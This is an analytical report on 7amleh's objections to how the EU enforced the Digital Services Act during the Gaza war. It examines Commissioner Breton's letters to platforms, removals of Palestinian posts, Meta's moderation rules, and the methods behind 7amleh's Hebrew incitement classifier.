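# 7amleh and the EU Digital Services Act during the Gaza war

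## Breton's letters to the platforms and the objections to them

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian non-profit organisation that works on digital rights. It documents the removal of Palestinian posts and accounts, as well as hate speech and incitement against Palestinians that platforms leave online. Its observatory, 7or, collects and verifies individual reports. Its Violence Indicator, a language model launched in October 2023, classifies violent and hateful posts in Hebrew. Since the Gaza war began that month, 7amleh has argued that the European Union enforces the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, in a way that makes both the removals and the hate speech worse. The dispute began with four letters that EU commissioner Thierry Breton sent to technology companies in the week after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

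### What the Act requires

The 2022 Act treats illegal content and systemic risk differently, and most of the argument over Breton's letters is about that difference.

The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. The Act does not itself outlaw any speech; other laws define incitement and terrorist propaganda. Platforms have no general duty to look for illegal posts, but once a platform knows of one, it must remove it "expeditiously" or risk losing its protection from liability. Anyone may send a platform a notice about a post, and the platform must decide on it in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the Act sets no deadline in hours.

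The rules on systemic risk apply only to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the harms that could arise from the design or use of their services, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The harms include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, civic discourse, public security and fundamental rights, among them freedom of expression and non-discrimination. These rules also cover disinformation, much of which is lawful. A platform might address it by changing its recommendation system or labelling manipulated images.

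The European Commission is the main supervisor of very large platforms, while a national regulator in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, supervises other services. The Commission can demand information, open proceedings and, if it finds a breach, fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Before imposing a fine, it must show the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for comments. When the war began, these rules had applied to the largest platforms for about two months.

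### The letter to Musk

Breton was commissioner for the internal market and the public face of the Act's enforcement. On 10 October Breton (2023) wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), about "indications" that people were using the platform to spread illegal content and disinformation in the EU after the Hamas attacks.

Breton wrote that X had to be clear about what it permitted and "consistently and diligently enforce" its policies. He said an overnight change to its public interest policies had left many European users uncertain. X also had to act on notices of illegal content in a timely, diligent and objective way, removing posts "when warranted". He said qualified sources had told him that potentially illegal posts were still circulating after authorities had flagged them. He also asked for "proportionate and effective mitigation measures" against the risks disinformation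 posed to public security and civic discourse, citing old pictures from unrelated wars and video game footage presented as military footage.

Breton also wanted Musk to make sure that X's systems worked and to report to his team on the company's crisis measures. He expected X to be in contact with law enforcement and Europol, the EU's police agency, and to respond promptly to their requests. He wanted an answer within 24 hours and said the answer would go into the Commission's file on X's compliance. He closed by reminding Musk that penalties could follow an investigation and a finding of non-compliance.

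Breton gave Musk 24 hours to answer but set no deadline for taking down posts, a detail that some later critics overlooked. He did not identify any individual post or cite any article of the Act.

### The letters to Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Breton's 11 October letter to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was milder. In the passages quoted in Engadget's *EU official gives Mark Zuckerberg 24 hours to respond*, he credited Meta for its work before the recent election in Slovakia, including faster responses and more fact-checking, then complained about deepfakes. Much of the letter was about elections, and Allyn (2023), reporting for NPR, noted that Breton was thinking of coming votes in Poland and the Netherlands as well as the war. The letter, as quoted by The Tribune, also repeated the expectation of contact with Europol in almost the same words.

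Breton shifted his emphasis to children in his letter to TikTok on 12 October. He told its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, that the company had a "particular obligation" to protect young users from videos of hostage taking (The Washington Times, 2023). He again wanted an answer within 24 hours, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU warns TikTok over ‘illegal content and disinformation’* (2023).

Breton wrote to Google and YouTube on 13 October. He again put minors first, but he also asked YouTube to separate reliable news sources from terrorist propaganda and manipulated content, as quoted in Fox Business' *EU official warns Google, YouTube about Hamas-Israel disinformation*. He mentioned possible penalties but dropped the 24-hour deadline, a change that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab noted in *As Israel and Hamas go to war* (2023).

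### The formal requests that followed

None of the four letters looks like a formal request for information, the tool the Act gives the Commission for questioning a platform. Under Article 67, such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a "reasonable period" for the answer and mention the fines for false or misleading replies.

The Commission sent X a formal request for information on 12 October about the alleged spread of disinformation and "terrorist and violent content and hate speech", according to the European Commission's *The Commission sends request for information to X* (2023). Breton's letter had filled about a page; the formal request ran to 40 pages of specific questions, according to eNCA's *EU to investigate Musk's X for potential Hamas-Israel conflict disinfo*. X had until 18 October to answer questions about its crisis response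 protocol and until 31 October to answer the rest, according to the press release reproduced in CDE Almería's *The European Commission sends a request for information to X* (2023).

The Commission sent requests to Meta and TikTok on 19 October. It gave TikTok until 25 October to answer questions about its crisis response and until 8 November to answer questions about elections and minors (European Commission, 2023). Meta had the same two deadlines. YouTube had received no request by 26 October, when DFRLab published its analysis. The shortest deadline the Commission set when it used its formal powers was therefore six days. X's answers later contributed to the formal proceedings that the Commission opened against the company in December (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, 2023).

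Breton published his letters on his own X and Bluesky accounts, and DFRLab found no sign that the Commission itself had released them. Its analysts, Rose Jackson and Jacqueline Malaret, concluded that the letters "did not seem to have a basis in DSA processes", although some phrasing resembled Articles 16 and 35. The Record's *European Commission misfires in initial DSA enforcement, experts say* reported Jackson's view that the EU should be careful not to let its conduct in a crisis become the default reading of the law.

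Article 36 of the Act sets out an emergency procedure. The Commission can order platforms to assess and limit their contribution to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU, and to report back by a set date, but only if a board of national regulators recommends it. Breton cited no such recommendation, and the EU did not expect to have that part of the system in place until February 2024.

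### The joint letter of 17 October

A week after the letter to Musk, a group of civil society organisations wrote to Breton, including 7amleh, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and European Digital Rights. The copy published by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, *Civil society open letter to Commissioner Breton* (2023), lists 29 signatories. The digital rights group Access Now gave a total of 30 in *When tackling illegal online content related to conflict in Gaza*, counting itself, ARTICLE 19 and 28 others.

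The objectors disputed Breton's reading of the Act but backed its "robust enforcement". They welcomed the Commission's efforts to make X comply and accepted that the enforcement team's mandate included questioning platforms about illegal content and disinformation. They were also alarmed by possible breaches at Meta and especially at X.

In his reply, signed on 27 November, Breton defended the letters as a way to point out risks and incidents and to ask for urgent action. He mentioned a recommendation of 18 October in which the Commission urged member states to get their regulators working early, and he invited the groups to a roundtable. ARTICLE 19 and Access Now answered in January 2024 with *Response to Commissioner Breton on civil society calls for a precise interpretation*. It dates the joint letter to 28 October, but the letter itself and Breton's reply both have 17 October. The text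 of the Act supports some of the objections better than others.

#### Illegal content and disinformation

The signatories accused Breton of drawing a "false equivalence" between illegal content and disinformation. They wrote that disinformation is a broad category that neither European law nor international human rights law prohibits as such, and that the Act deals with it through duties of care over a platform's systems. In their view, Breton had instead emphasized fast removal.

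The critics were right about the law, since the Act separates illegal content from disinformation in the way they described, but their charge is too strong as a description of the Musk letter. Breton discussed notices of illegal content and disinformation in separate paragraphs, and mentioned removal only in the first. Engadget quotes a sentence on platform duties from the Meta letter. In it, Breton also separated action on notices of illegal content from "mitigation measures", listed the Act's rules on terms of service as a further duty, and did not mention removal.

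The signatories have a better case on emphasis. Breton introduced illegal content and disinformation in a single phrase, then placed both under the same deadline and the same reminder of penalties. He also left out freedom of expression when writing to Musk, although Article 35 tells platforms to give particular consideration to fundamental rights when they choose their measures. (To Zuckerberg he did write that the Act protects free speech against arbitrary decisions.)

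Breton answered this objection more fully than any other. He agreed that the Act distinguishes illegal from harmful content, and wrote that it "is not about qualifying individual online expressions as illegal or harmful". ARTICLE 19 and Access Now welcomed this confirmation. His answer settles the legal point, though it is a little hard to reconcile with his statement to Musk in October that certain images on X appeared to be "manifestly false or misleading".

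#### The 24 hours

One complaint was that the Act sets no deadline for removing content or responding to notices. That is true, but Breton had not claimed otherwise in his letter to Musk. Access Now added to the confusion by presenting the 24 hours in its statement as a time limit for responding to notices of illegal content.

The other complaint, that Breton had no legal basis for demanding an answer to himself or his team within a day, is much stronger. Breton replied that the Commission has discretion to set deadlines, "such as those for Requests for Information", that this is "normal administrative practice", and that companies may ask for extensions. Article 67 supports him on formal requests. His letter to Musk, however, stated no legal basis and lacked the warning about false answers that Article 67 requires. His reply therefore defends the requests that the Commission's services sent,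 but does not provide a legal basis for his own letters. Even when a request meets the requirements of Article 67, the Commission can fine a company for failing to reply only if it made the request by formal decision.

In their reply, ARTICLE 19 and Access Now distinguished normal administrative practice from a demand for answers within 24 hours that also refers to sanctions. They argued that such a demand gives platforms a reason to moderate too aggressively.

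The signatories also worried that public letters "in the name of DSA enforcement" could undermine the independence of the Commission's enforcement team. The Act does not prohibit commissioners from writing to companies publicly, so this objection concerns good administration. Breton said only that he had been open and transparent with the platforms from the beginning.

#### Companies' own rules

Platforms' terms of service often forbid more than the law does. The signatories argued that companies remove lawful posts when a state presses them to enforce those terms quickly. They also denied that the Act obliges companies to "consistently and diligently enforce" their own policies.

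The Act's text supports Breton's critics less than they suggested. Article 14 requires platforms to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their terms, so diligence is part of the duty, and one could argue that consistency follows from objectivity. Article 35 also lists changes to the terms "and their enforcement" among the measures a very large platform may take against systemic risks. But Article 14 also limits enforcement by requiring proportionality and due regard for users' rights. Breton left out these limits and pushed only for more enforcement.

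Breton did not address the signatories' objection. In November he repeated the position they had criticized, writing that the Commission makes sure platforms "effectively comply with their policies". ARTICLE 19 and Access Now answered that measures must be necessary and proportionate as well as effective.

#### Police and Europol

Finally, the signatories objected to Breton's expectation that X and Meta would be in contact with police and Europol. They noted that he had not specified any serious crime occurring in the EU that would justify this.

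Article 18 mostly supports the signatories' reading. A platform must go to the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of an offence threatening someone's life or safety. It then has to inform the member state concerned "promptly", and it can turn to Europol if it cannot tell which state that is. National authorities can also send a platform orders about specific content or users, each with a legal basis and reasons. Neither Article 18 nor the rules on orders set out a standing expectation of contact. The signatories did read Article 18 slightly too narrowly, because it also covers cases where the victim or the suspect lives in a member state. A threat to a hostage whose home is in France could qualify, wherever the crime took place.

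Breton's reply contains nothing on Europol or on Article 18, so he left this objection unanswered.

### Whom the letters left out

7amleh also made a complaint that the joint letter did not contain. In a briefing of about 1 November, it wrote that Breton's statements "appeared to omit Palestinian experiences" and that this framing contributed to discrimination against Palestinians' posts. Its EU advocacy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2023), developed the argument five days later in *The Digital Services Act and Palestinian Digital Rights*. She wrote that Breton had not explicitly mentioned Palestinians in his warnings to X, Meta and TikTok, or in a European Parliament debate on disinformation and illegal content on 18 October. In that debate, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, spoke of platforms as a tool for terrorists and of antisemitic and violent illegal content. According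 to Domínguez de Olazábal, Jourová did not mention that people may also use platforms to incite violence against Palestinians.

Breton's letter to Musk referred to the attacks by Hamas against Israel but did not mention Gaza or Palestinians. It is hard to say what this omission implies, because the duties he listed apply to any illegal content, in any language and against any target, and the formal request to X covered hate speech without specifying a target. Among the Commission's public descriptions of its formal requests, DFRLab found that only the one about Meta referred directly to the conflict, mentioning "the terrorist attacks across Israel by Hamas".

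7amleh inferred that a one-sided description leads to one-sided enforcement, but expressed this with varying confidence. Domínguez de Olazábal wrote that the statements "indicate the DSA may be applied with bias". The briefing was firmer, stating that the current approach to the Act "inadvertently contributes" to the erosion of Palestinian digital rights. Neither text links a particular removal to one of the letters.

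7amleh also appealed to the Act itself, calling non-discrimination among users one of its fundamental principles. The Act offers some support for this. It requires very large platforms to assess harm to the right to non-discrimination and to take account of regional and linguistic aspects in their assessments. A recital adds that the Act should be interpreted and applied in line with fundamental rights. These passages support the argument that the Commission should care about incitement in Hebrew as much as incitement in Arabic, but they do not oblige a commissioner to name every affected group in a letter.

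The signatories of 17 October had not raised the point, so Breton had no particular reason to answer it in November. He wrote then of "the current conflict in the Middle East", which was more neutral than his phrases in October, and again did not mention Palestinians. The January reply came somewhat closer to 7amleh's position. ARTICLE 19 and Access Now described the over-removal of protected speech during the conflict as a serious concern, asked regulators to hear civil society groups from outside the EU, and urged the Commission to enforce the Act "consistently, equally and impartially across all platforms".

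## How pressure under the Act could remove lawful Palestinian posts

7amleh's complaint about one-sided statements did not explain how pressure from Brussels could lead a company to delete a particular post. In *Palestinian Digital Rights and the Extraterritorial Impact*, a position paper for 7amleh, Domínguez de Olazábal (2024) described several ways this could happen. Platforms' known behavior supports some of them well. Others depend on what officials might do, and one hardly existed in the months her evidence covers.

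### From pressure to removal

The Commission enforces the Act, but it is also the EU's executive and has its own political aims. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that a company under threat of investigation will delete a doubtful post rather than study its context. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores its users' rights. But Breton's letters in October 2023 were mostly about what companies had left online, so leaving a post up probably seemed riskier than deleting it.

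National authorities can add to the pressure, because police or another administrative body can order a platform to act against a post before any court has ruled on it. An order must not cover more territory than its purpose strictly requires. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that Israel's Ministry of Justice could use its contacts in EU states to prompt such orders, but she cites no case of this happening. Authorities use this power very unevenly. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) lists 744 orders from Germany concerning Facebook, 65 from France and none from Austria.

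Platforms handle trusted flaggers' notices before everyone else's, and Domínguez de Olazábal expects them to assess these notices less thoroughly because of that priority. Human Rights Watch, in *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), raised a similar worry. A platform that ignores such a notice takes a legal risk, so it will probably treat the notice as an order, and police forces can become trusted flaggers too. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that groups already reporting hate speech under a voluntary EU code of 2016 might gain the status automatically, but the Act requires each applicant to convince a Digital Services Coordinator that it has expertise, works accurately and is independent of the platforms. Fewer than 10% of member states had formally appointed a coordinator by 20 October 2023, according to *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023), so trusted flaggers under the Act can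 have prompted few, if any, of the removals in the first months of the war.

The best-documented way for lawful posts to be removed is under the companies' own rules. Domínguez de Olazábal cites platforms' transparency reports and the Commission's database of moderation decisions as evidence that companies check reported posts against their own terms before they consider the law. For Palestinian posts, the most important of these rules is Meta's policy on Dangerous Organizations and Individuals. It bans praise of and support for groups on Meta's list of dangerous organizations, which draws heavily on US terrorist designations and includes Hamas. The policy permits news reporting and neutral discussion, but, as Human Rights Watch noted, Meta removes a post when the user's intention is unclear.

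Domínguez de Olazábal also expects the Act to increase automated moderation. Platforms with billions of posts can hardly act quickly on illegal content by hand, but software is poor at telling terrorist propaganda from a news report about it. The Act encourages automation indirectly, and it is hard to say how much it adds, since Meta says its automated tools already find, before anyone reports it, more than 90% of the content it judges to break its rules.

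A post that is illegal in Germany may be lawful elsewhere, and a platform can comply by blocking it only in Germany. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks a cautious company may instead delete it across the EU or worldwide. This wider removal is almost automatic when the company relies on its own rules, because those rules apply everywhere.

### One Arabic post, written in Berlin

Suppose a woman in Berlin posts on Instagram in Arabic in March 2024, mourning a cousin who died in an air strike on Gaza. She calls him a "shaheed", or martyr. A stranger reports the post as illegal support for terrorism. The stranger has to explain why it is illegal, and Instagram has to decide on the report diligently and objectively.

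If a trusted flagger had sent the report, Instagram would have to deal with it sooner. As a safeguard, a coordinator can suspend a flagger whose notices are often imprecise or wrong. If German police had sent an order, Instagram would have to tell the woman about the order, the reasons for it and the territory it covered.

Instagram checks its own rules first. Until July 2024 Meta treated "shaheed" as a strong sign of praise when it referred to someone on its list of dangerous people. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), a study of Facebook and Instagram for 7amleh, found that Meta also acted against users mourning civilians. A classifier or a hurried moderator may not be able to tell a cousin from a fighter. The Act requires Instagram to apply its rules with due regard for the woman's freedom of expression, but if that safeguard fails, Instagram removes the post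 before anyone has asked whether it broke German law.

She should now receive a statement of reasons, which must identify the rule or law, describe the facts, disclose any use of automation and, where relevant, specify where the removal applies. This removal applies worldwide, so her relatives in Jordan cannot see the post either.

She then has at least six months to complain to Instagram free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, found that Meta had removed a video about Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal without human review of either decision. In more than 300 of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected worldwide, users could not appeal at all.

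If Instagram rejects her complaint, she can take it to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company at little or no cost. Instagram has to cooperate in good faith but does not have to accept the body's decision, though a court could bind it. All of these remedies come after the removal, which is a serious weakness for posts about a funeral, a protest or an attack in progress.

### The pressure for speed

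Unlike the Act, two other EU instruments set time limits in hours. The voluntary hate speech code commits platforms to assess most reports within 24 hours, and the Terrorist Content Regulation gives them one hour to carry out a removal order. The Commission cited both in its Recommendation, which it announced on 18 October 2023 and adopted two days later.

In *Coordinating responses to incidents* (2023), the European Commission wanted member states to coordinate their response before illegal content could seriously threaten public security. It said it was "of crucial importance" that national authorities find illegal content swiftly and issue removal orders. It also wanted the revised hate speech code to help platforms anticipate waves of hate speech before posts went viral. In *The War On Gaza Is Not An Excuse To Silence People Online*, Access Now accepted the need for cooperation but objected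 to prompt orders that relied on the cross-border mechanism of the Terrorist Content Regulation.

The Recommendation was not binding, expired in February 2024 and added no duties for platforms. The Commission also mentioned keeping copies of removed posts so that platforms could restore any removed by mistake. Domínguez de Olazábal suggests that the words "intimidating groups of population" may allude to antisemitic content. This reading is weak, because the words would fit threats against Muslims or Palestinians just as well. Her point about haste is stronger, because the Commission repeatedly asked for swift action when posts about the war were especially hard to judge.

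The Terrorist Content Regulation goes further than the Act. An authority in one member state can order a platform to remove a post or block it throughout the EU, and the platform cannot contest the order before complying. Authorities can also send a referral, a non-binding request that the platform check a post against its own rules, which lacks the safeguards that come with orders.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts about this regulation for a 2025 report. It found that authorities generally try to target only clearly terrorist content. But interviewees said that a company expecting an order may act on a referral without assessing the post properly. After two orders within a year, an authority can declare a platform "exposed to terrorist content" and require extra measures, and companies may over-moderate to avoid this. FRA concluded that Muslims and Arabic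 speakers run a heightened risk of losing lawful posts. Although the interviewees were not a representative sample and were discussing a different law from the Act, the report is the best independent support for the mechanism 7amleh describes.

### The dispute over the IHRA definition

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a working definition of antisemitism in 2016. The definition centres on hatred of Jews, but most of the examples attached to it mention Israel. One is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. The text states that the definition is not legally binding and that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic.

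7amleh fears that authorities and flaggers will treat the definition as law and so classify criticism of Israel as "illegal hate speech". Domínguez de Olazábal describes years of lobbying for this. In October 2020 Commission vice-president Jourová took part in an online event that followed talks between the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith and the Commission's coordinator on antisemitism. A central message of the event was that the Act should encourage platforms to adopt the definition. In June 2023 Israel's foreign minister, Eli Cohen, called on technology companies to adopt it. CEJI and LICRA, two groups that report posts under the hate speech code, also endorse the definition. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that there is no way to check how often it affects moderation.

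The lobbying did not get the IHRA definition into the Act. Other EU law requires member states to criminalise intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, religion, or national or ethnic origin. Calling Israel a racist state does not meet that test merely because it resembles an IHRA example. 7amleh's fear is more plausible earlier, when a flagger applies the definition and a hurried moderator accepts the flag without checking it.

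Groups that fight antisemitism see the Act as a useful tool. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit, monitors social media, classifies posts using the IHRA definition and reports them to platforms. The case for doing this under the Act is reasonable. Incitement against Jews is a crime in the EU, anyone may report it, and the largest platforms must treat the spread of illegal hate speech as a systemic risk. A shared definition can also help moderators recognise coded hatred, such as the use of "Zionists" to mean Jews.

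Meta's own rules show how hard it is to separate political criticism from hate speech. In July 2024 the company said it would remove attacks on "Zionists" where the word meant Jews or Israelis and came with dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm or denials of existence. Mondoweiss, a news site, described a case from Cristiano's study in which Meta suspended an account for a post that shared a clip of the Israeli historian Ilan Pappé calling for equal citizenship. The user had added that "Zio's want supremacy and nothing else". This can be read as criticism of an ideology, but many Jews regard "Zio" as a slur. Meta based its decision on a company rule, and neither the Act nor the IHRA definition required it.

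### The evidence of removals

Domínguez de Olazábal's main evidence is 127 reports of violations that 7or received from the EU between 7 October 2023 and late January 2024. She does not break these down by platform, country or rule, or say how many were removals. 7or also counts hate speech left online as a violation. Of the 1,009 violations that 7amleh had verified worldwide by early November, 411 concerned censorship. Only people who knew of 7or could report to it, and the site added the option to report from Europe only in October 2023, so there is no pre-war figure for comparison. She also interviewed five affected EU users, whom she does not name for security reasons. Their accounts can illustrate the problem but not show how common it was.

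Domínguez de Olazábal cites Human Rights Watch's research as support, referring to more than 100 cases in 16 member states. Human Rights Watch invited reports of censorship from any viewpoint and reviewed 1,285 of them. It kept the 1,050 for which it had enough evidence, and 1,049 of these involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Its list of the countries where most of the content originated includes 15 EU member states but doesn't give the number of cases in each. The figure of 16 may come from her interview with the researchers in March 2024.

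Human Rights Watch checked the posts for incitement, which makes its cases stronger evidence than unverified complaints, but it warned that the cases do not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. It named Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, inconsistent exceptions for news, deference to governments and automation as causes. It mentioned Breton's letter and trusted flaggers only when discussing what governments outside Israel might be requesting. In these cases, Meta most often cited its rule against spam, which has little to do with European law on terrorism or hate speech.

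The 249 German removal orders are even weaker evidence about the Act, because Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office issued them under a different law, the Terrorist Content Regulation. It sent them after the Hamas attack, mostly to Telegram, which was not then a very large online platform. The first 27 targeted propaganda from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024). The police had tried referrals first, and after the orders the platforms blocked the material in the EU. Nobody had challenged these orders, though that does not prove every post was unlawful.

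Voluntary requests may contribute more to over-removal than orders, because companies can judge them by their own rules. The same police office sent 7,240 voluntary requests in 2023 and 17,045 in 2024, while its orders rose from 249 to 482, according to heise online's *BKA has significantly more online content deleted* (2025). Companies acted on 87.4% of the requests in 2024. These figures are not limited to posts about the Gaza war.

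Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University worked with a much larger set of 3,520 cases that Facebook and Instagram users reported to 7or between January 2021 and December 2025. Mondoweiss wrote that in almost 70% of them users were not clearly told which policies they had violated. The exact figure, 67.5%, is actually the share of cases in which the researchers could not identify a rule. Sometimes they inferred the rule from the post when Meta had not named it. In other cases they had no screenshot, so Meta may have named a rule without their knowing. The share of cases in which users were not told the rule could therefore be higher or lower.

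Cristiano also found signs that Meta made more mistakes during the war. The company acknowledged 14 wrongful removals before 7 October 2023 and 248 afterwards. But the sample consists of people who believed Meta had treated them unfairly, and Cristiano accepts that it cannot show whether Meta removes Palestinian content more often than other content. The sample offers even weaker support for his conclusion that the erasure was intentional.

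About 55% of the cases came before 7 October 2023, when the Act had barely begun to apply to Meta. Among cases with an identifiable rule, the policy on dangerous organisations accounted for 62.7% of the earlier ones and 48.4% of the later ones. Meta was therefore using the policy heavily against Palestinian content before the Act could have had much effect.

### Other causes, and how to tell them apart

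Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts under their own rules, without a court order. Israeli prosecutors had sent 9,500 such requests about the war by mid-November 2023, nearly 60% of them to Meta, according to media reports that Human Rights Watch cited. An Israeli official put the platforms' compliance at 94%. The practice is older than the Act. In 2021 the unit made 5,990 requests, and platforms complied with 82%. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called Meta's compliance with such requests "a long-standing practice" in The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026). Because removals under Meta's rules apply worldwide, these requests could also take down posts written in Berlin.

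Meta also made its filters stricter. It normally acted on a comment when its software was 80% confident that the comment broke the rules. After the attack it cut this threshold to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. A lower threshold catches more hateful comments but also more harmless ones. Meta said it lowered the threshold because more comments from Palestinians broke its rules. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported that the 25% threshold applied only in the Palestinian territories and that Muslim employees objected to it.

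This change is a good explanation for lost comments in Gaza and the West Bank, but a poor one for removals in the EU. Meta also lowered the threshold for removing graphic content. The Oversight Board reported that this change also covered content from Israel and Gaza, and that it was still in force on 11 December 2023. A third measure probably did reach users in Germany: Meta said on 13 October that it was recommending less content that might break its rules. That was two days after Breton's letter to Zuckerberg, so European pressure may have played a part, but Meta had plenty of other reasons to act that week. Users can also cause removals by reporting posts, and 7amleh later blamed coordinated mass reporting, along with automation and government requests.

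Domínguez de Olazábal acknowledges that removals in the EU result both from the Act and from platforms' worldwide policies, and concludes that enforcement "may, and seemingly has" contributed to violations. Her evidence supports "may" well, but "seemingly has" goes too far because she does not connect any of the 127 reports to a step taken under the Act.

To link the removal of lawful Palestinian posts to pressure under the Act, researchers would need to know what prompted each removal, whether a user's notice, a trusted flagger, an order, a referral, the Cyber Unit or the platform's own software. In the Commission's database of moderation decisions, platforms record whether they relied on the law or their own rules, whether they used automation and where the removal applies. They do not include the post itself, so researchers cannot pick out the entries about Palestine. Meta's *DSA Transparency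 Report* (2024) sorts 679 government orders concerning Facebook by type, including 125 for hate speech, but that breakdown does not identify the conflict or the language.

Researchers could also compare similar Arabic posts from Germany and from a country outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, before and after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. They would have to check how many posts in a random sample of those removed were lawful. If platforms removed lawful posts more often in Germany after Breton's letters, with no similar rise in Britain, 7amleh's case would be much stronger. An equal rise in Britain would not refute it, because a company that responded to the Act by removing posts worldwide would remove them in Britain too. Only the companies' internal records could then show why they changed their rules and thresholds in October 2023.

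## Hebrew incitement and the demand for even enforcement

7amleh also objects to what platforms leave online. In her 2024 position paper, Domínguez de Olazábal wrote that "selective pressure to remove only portions of inflammatory content", while violent speech against Palestinians stays up, leads to discrimination and harm. She had in mind EU officials such as Breton, whose letters did not mention Palestinians. She also argued that violent speech online leads to violence offline, citing the West Bank village of Huwara, where she says Israeli settlers used X to incite a pogrom in early 2023.

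She does not say which legal rule the selective pressure breaks. It is most likely Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include ethnic origin, religion and language. Article 1 of the Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), makes protecting Charter rights one of the Act's aims. But the Charter binds the Commission and not X, so 7amleh's complaint contains two separate claims. The first is that the Commission pressed platforms about some incitement and ignored comparable incitement in Hebrew. The second is that platforms moderate Hebrew badly, which they might do whatever the Commission says. Most of 7amleh's evidence concerns the platforms.

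### How the Violence Indicator counts posts

The largest numbers come from the Violence Indicator. *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025) describes how 7amleh gathers the posts. On X, it searches for a list of hateful and violent keywords and hashtags. On Facebook, it collects posts and comments from hundreds of selected pages. Classifiers then flag hate speech and identify its motive, and larger language models sort the texts into finer categories. 7amleh's staff labelled the examples used to train the models, according to *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (Qadi, 2026).

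| Period | Posts flagged | What 7amleh collected |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 October 2023 | 19,000 | 23,000 Hebrew posts on X |
| 7–18 October 2023 | 103,000 | 120,000 posts, total by platform not given |
| 6 October to about 1 November 2023 | over 590,000 | Several platforms, mostly X, total not given |
| 2024 | 12,482,041 | X and Facebook, total not given |
| 2025 | 125,947 | X and Facebook, total not given |

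The first figure became the best known. 7amleh (2023) announced it on 12 October, and ARTICLE 19's *Gaza*, a joint statement by 7amleh and dozens of other groups, added that it came from 23,000 tweets. Neither text explains how 7amleh chose those tweets. If it searched for violent words, as it later did on X, it would probably have found a high share of violent posts, and the 83% would be weak evidence about Hebrew posts in general. 7amleh also put 30% of the cases into a category that mixed incitement with "fake news", so some of the 19,000 may have been false claims rather than threats.

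7amleh published the second figure a week later (7amleh, 2023) and the third in its November briefing. By then, the running total had grown almost sixfold in two weeks. Some of that growth probably came from wider data collection.

Qadi reports a much stranger change in 2025, when the Hebrew total fell 99% from the previous year, and does not explain it. X had changed its rules on data access in January 2024, and Salahat and Qadi wrote that rising costs had affected collection from that September. They warned readers not to mistake such changes for a decline in hate speech. Their warning is sensible, but it also means that the increases are not a direct measure of rising hatred.

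7amleh's definition is also wider than the law's. It includes hoping for harm, approving of violence and pejorative remarks about someone's political opinions. EU rules on criminal incitement do not cover hatred based on political opinion. In 2024 the classifier assigned a political motive to 8.7 million of the 12.5 million posts. Many of those may also attack Palestinians as a people, but the index is not a count of illegal posts. Salahat and Qadi do not describe a check on whether the target is Palestinian, so abuse of an Israeli politician could in principle be counted.

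Salahat and Qadi also draw too much from the gap between platforms. X supplied 79% of the flagged posts in 2024, although only 37% of Israeli users are on X and 87% are on Facebook. They concluded that X does not moderate violent Hebrew content "at all". But a search for violent words finds violent posts by design, whereas a collection of comments from chosen pages includes many harmless ones. The gap could therefore appear even if both companies moderated Hebrew equally well.

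### How many flagged posts were violent

Salahat and Qadi estimate the system's accuracy at 84%, meaning that it classifies 84% of all posts, violent and harmless, correctly. Correcting the totals requires the system's precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually violent, which 7amleh has not published.

At 84% accuracy, the classifier would have mislabeled 3,680 of the 23,000 October tweets. Even if every mistake was a harmless tweet flagged as violent, about 15,300 of the 19,000 flagged tweets would still be violent by 7amleh's definition. The early figure is therefore fairly reliable, provided the classifier was as accurate in its first days as in the later estimate.

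No such limit exists for the 12.5 million, because 7amleh did not say how many posts it had collected. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 84% of violent posts and 84% of harmless ones. If half the collected posts are violent, it flags 42,000 correctly and 8,000 wrongly for every 100,000 collected. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are violent, is then 84%, or about 10.5 million of the 12.5 million. If only 8% of the collected posts are violent, it flags 6,720 correctly and 14,720 wrongly, and its precision is 31%, or about 3.9 million posts.

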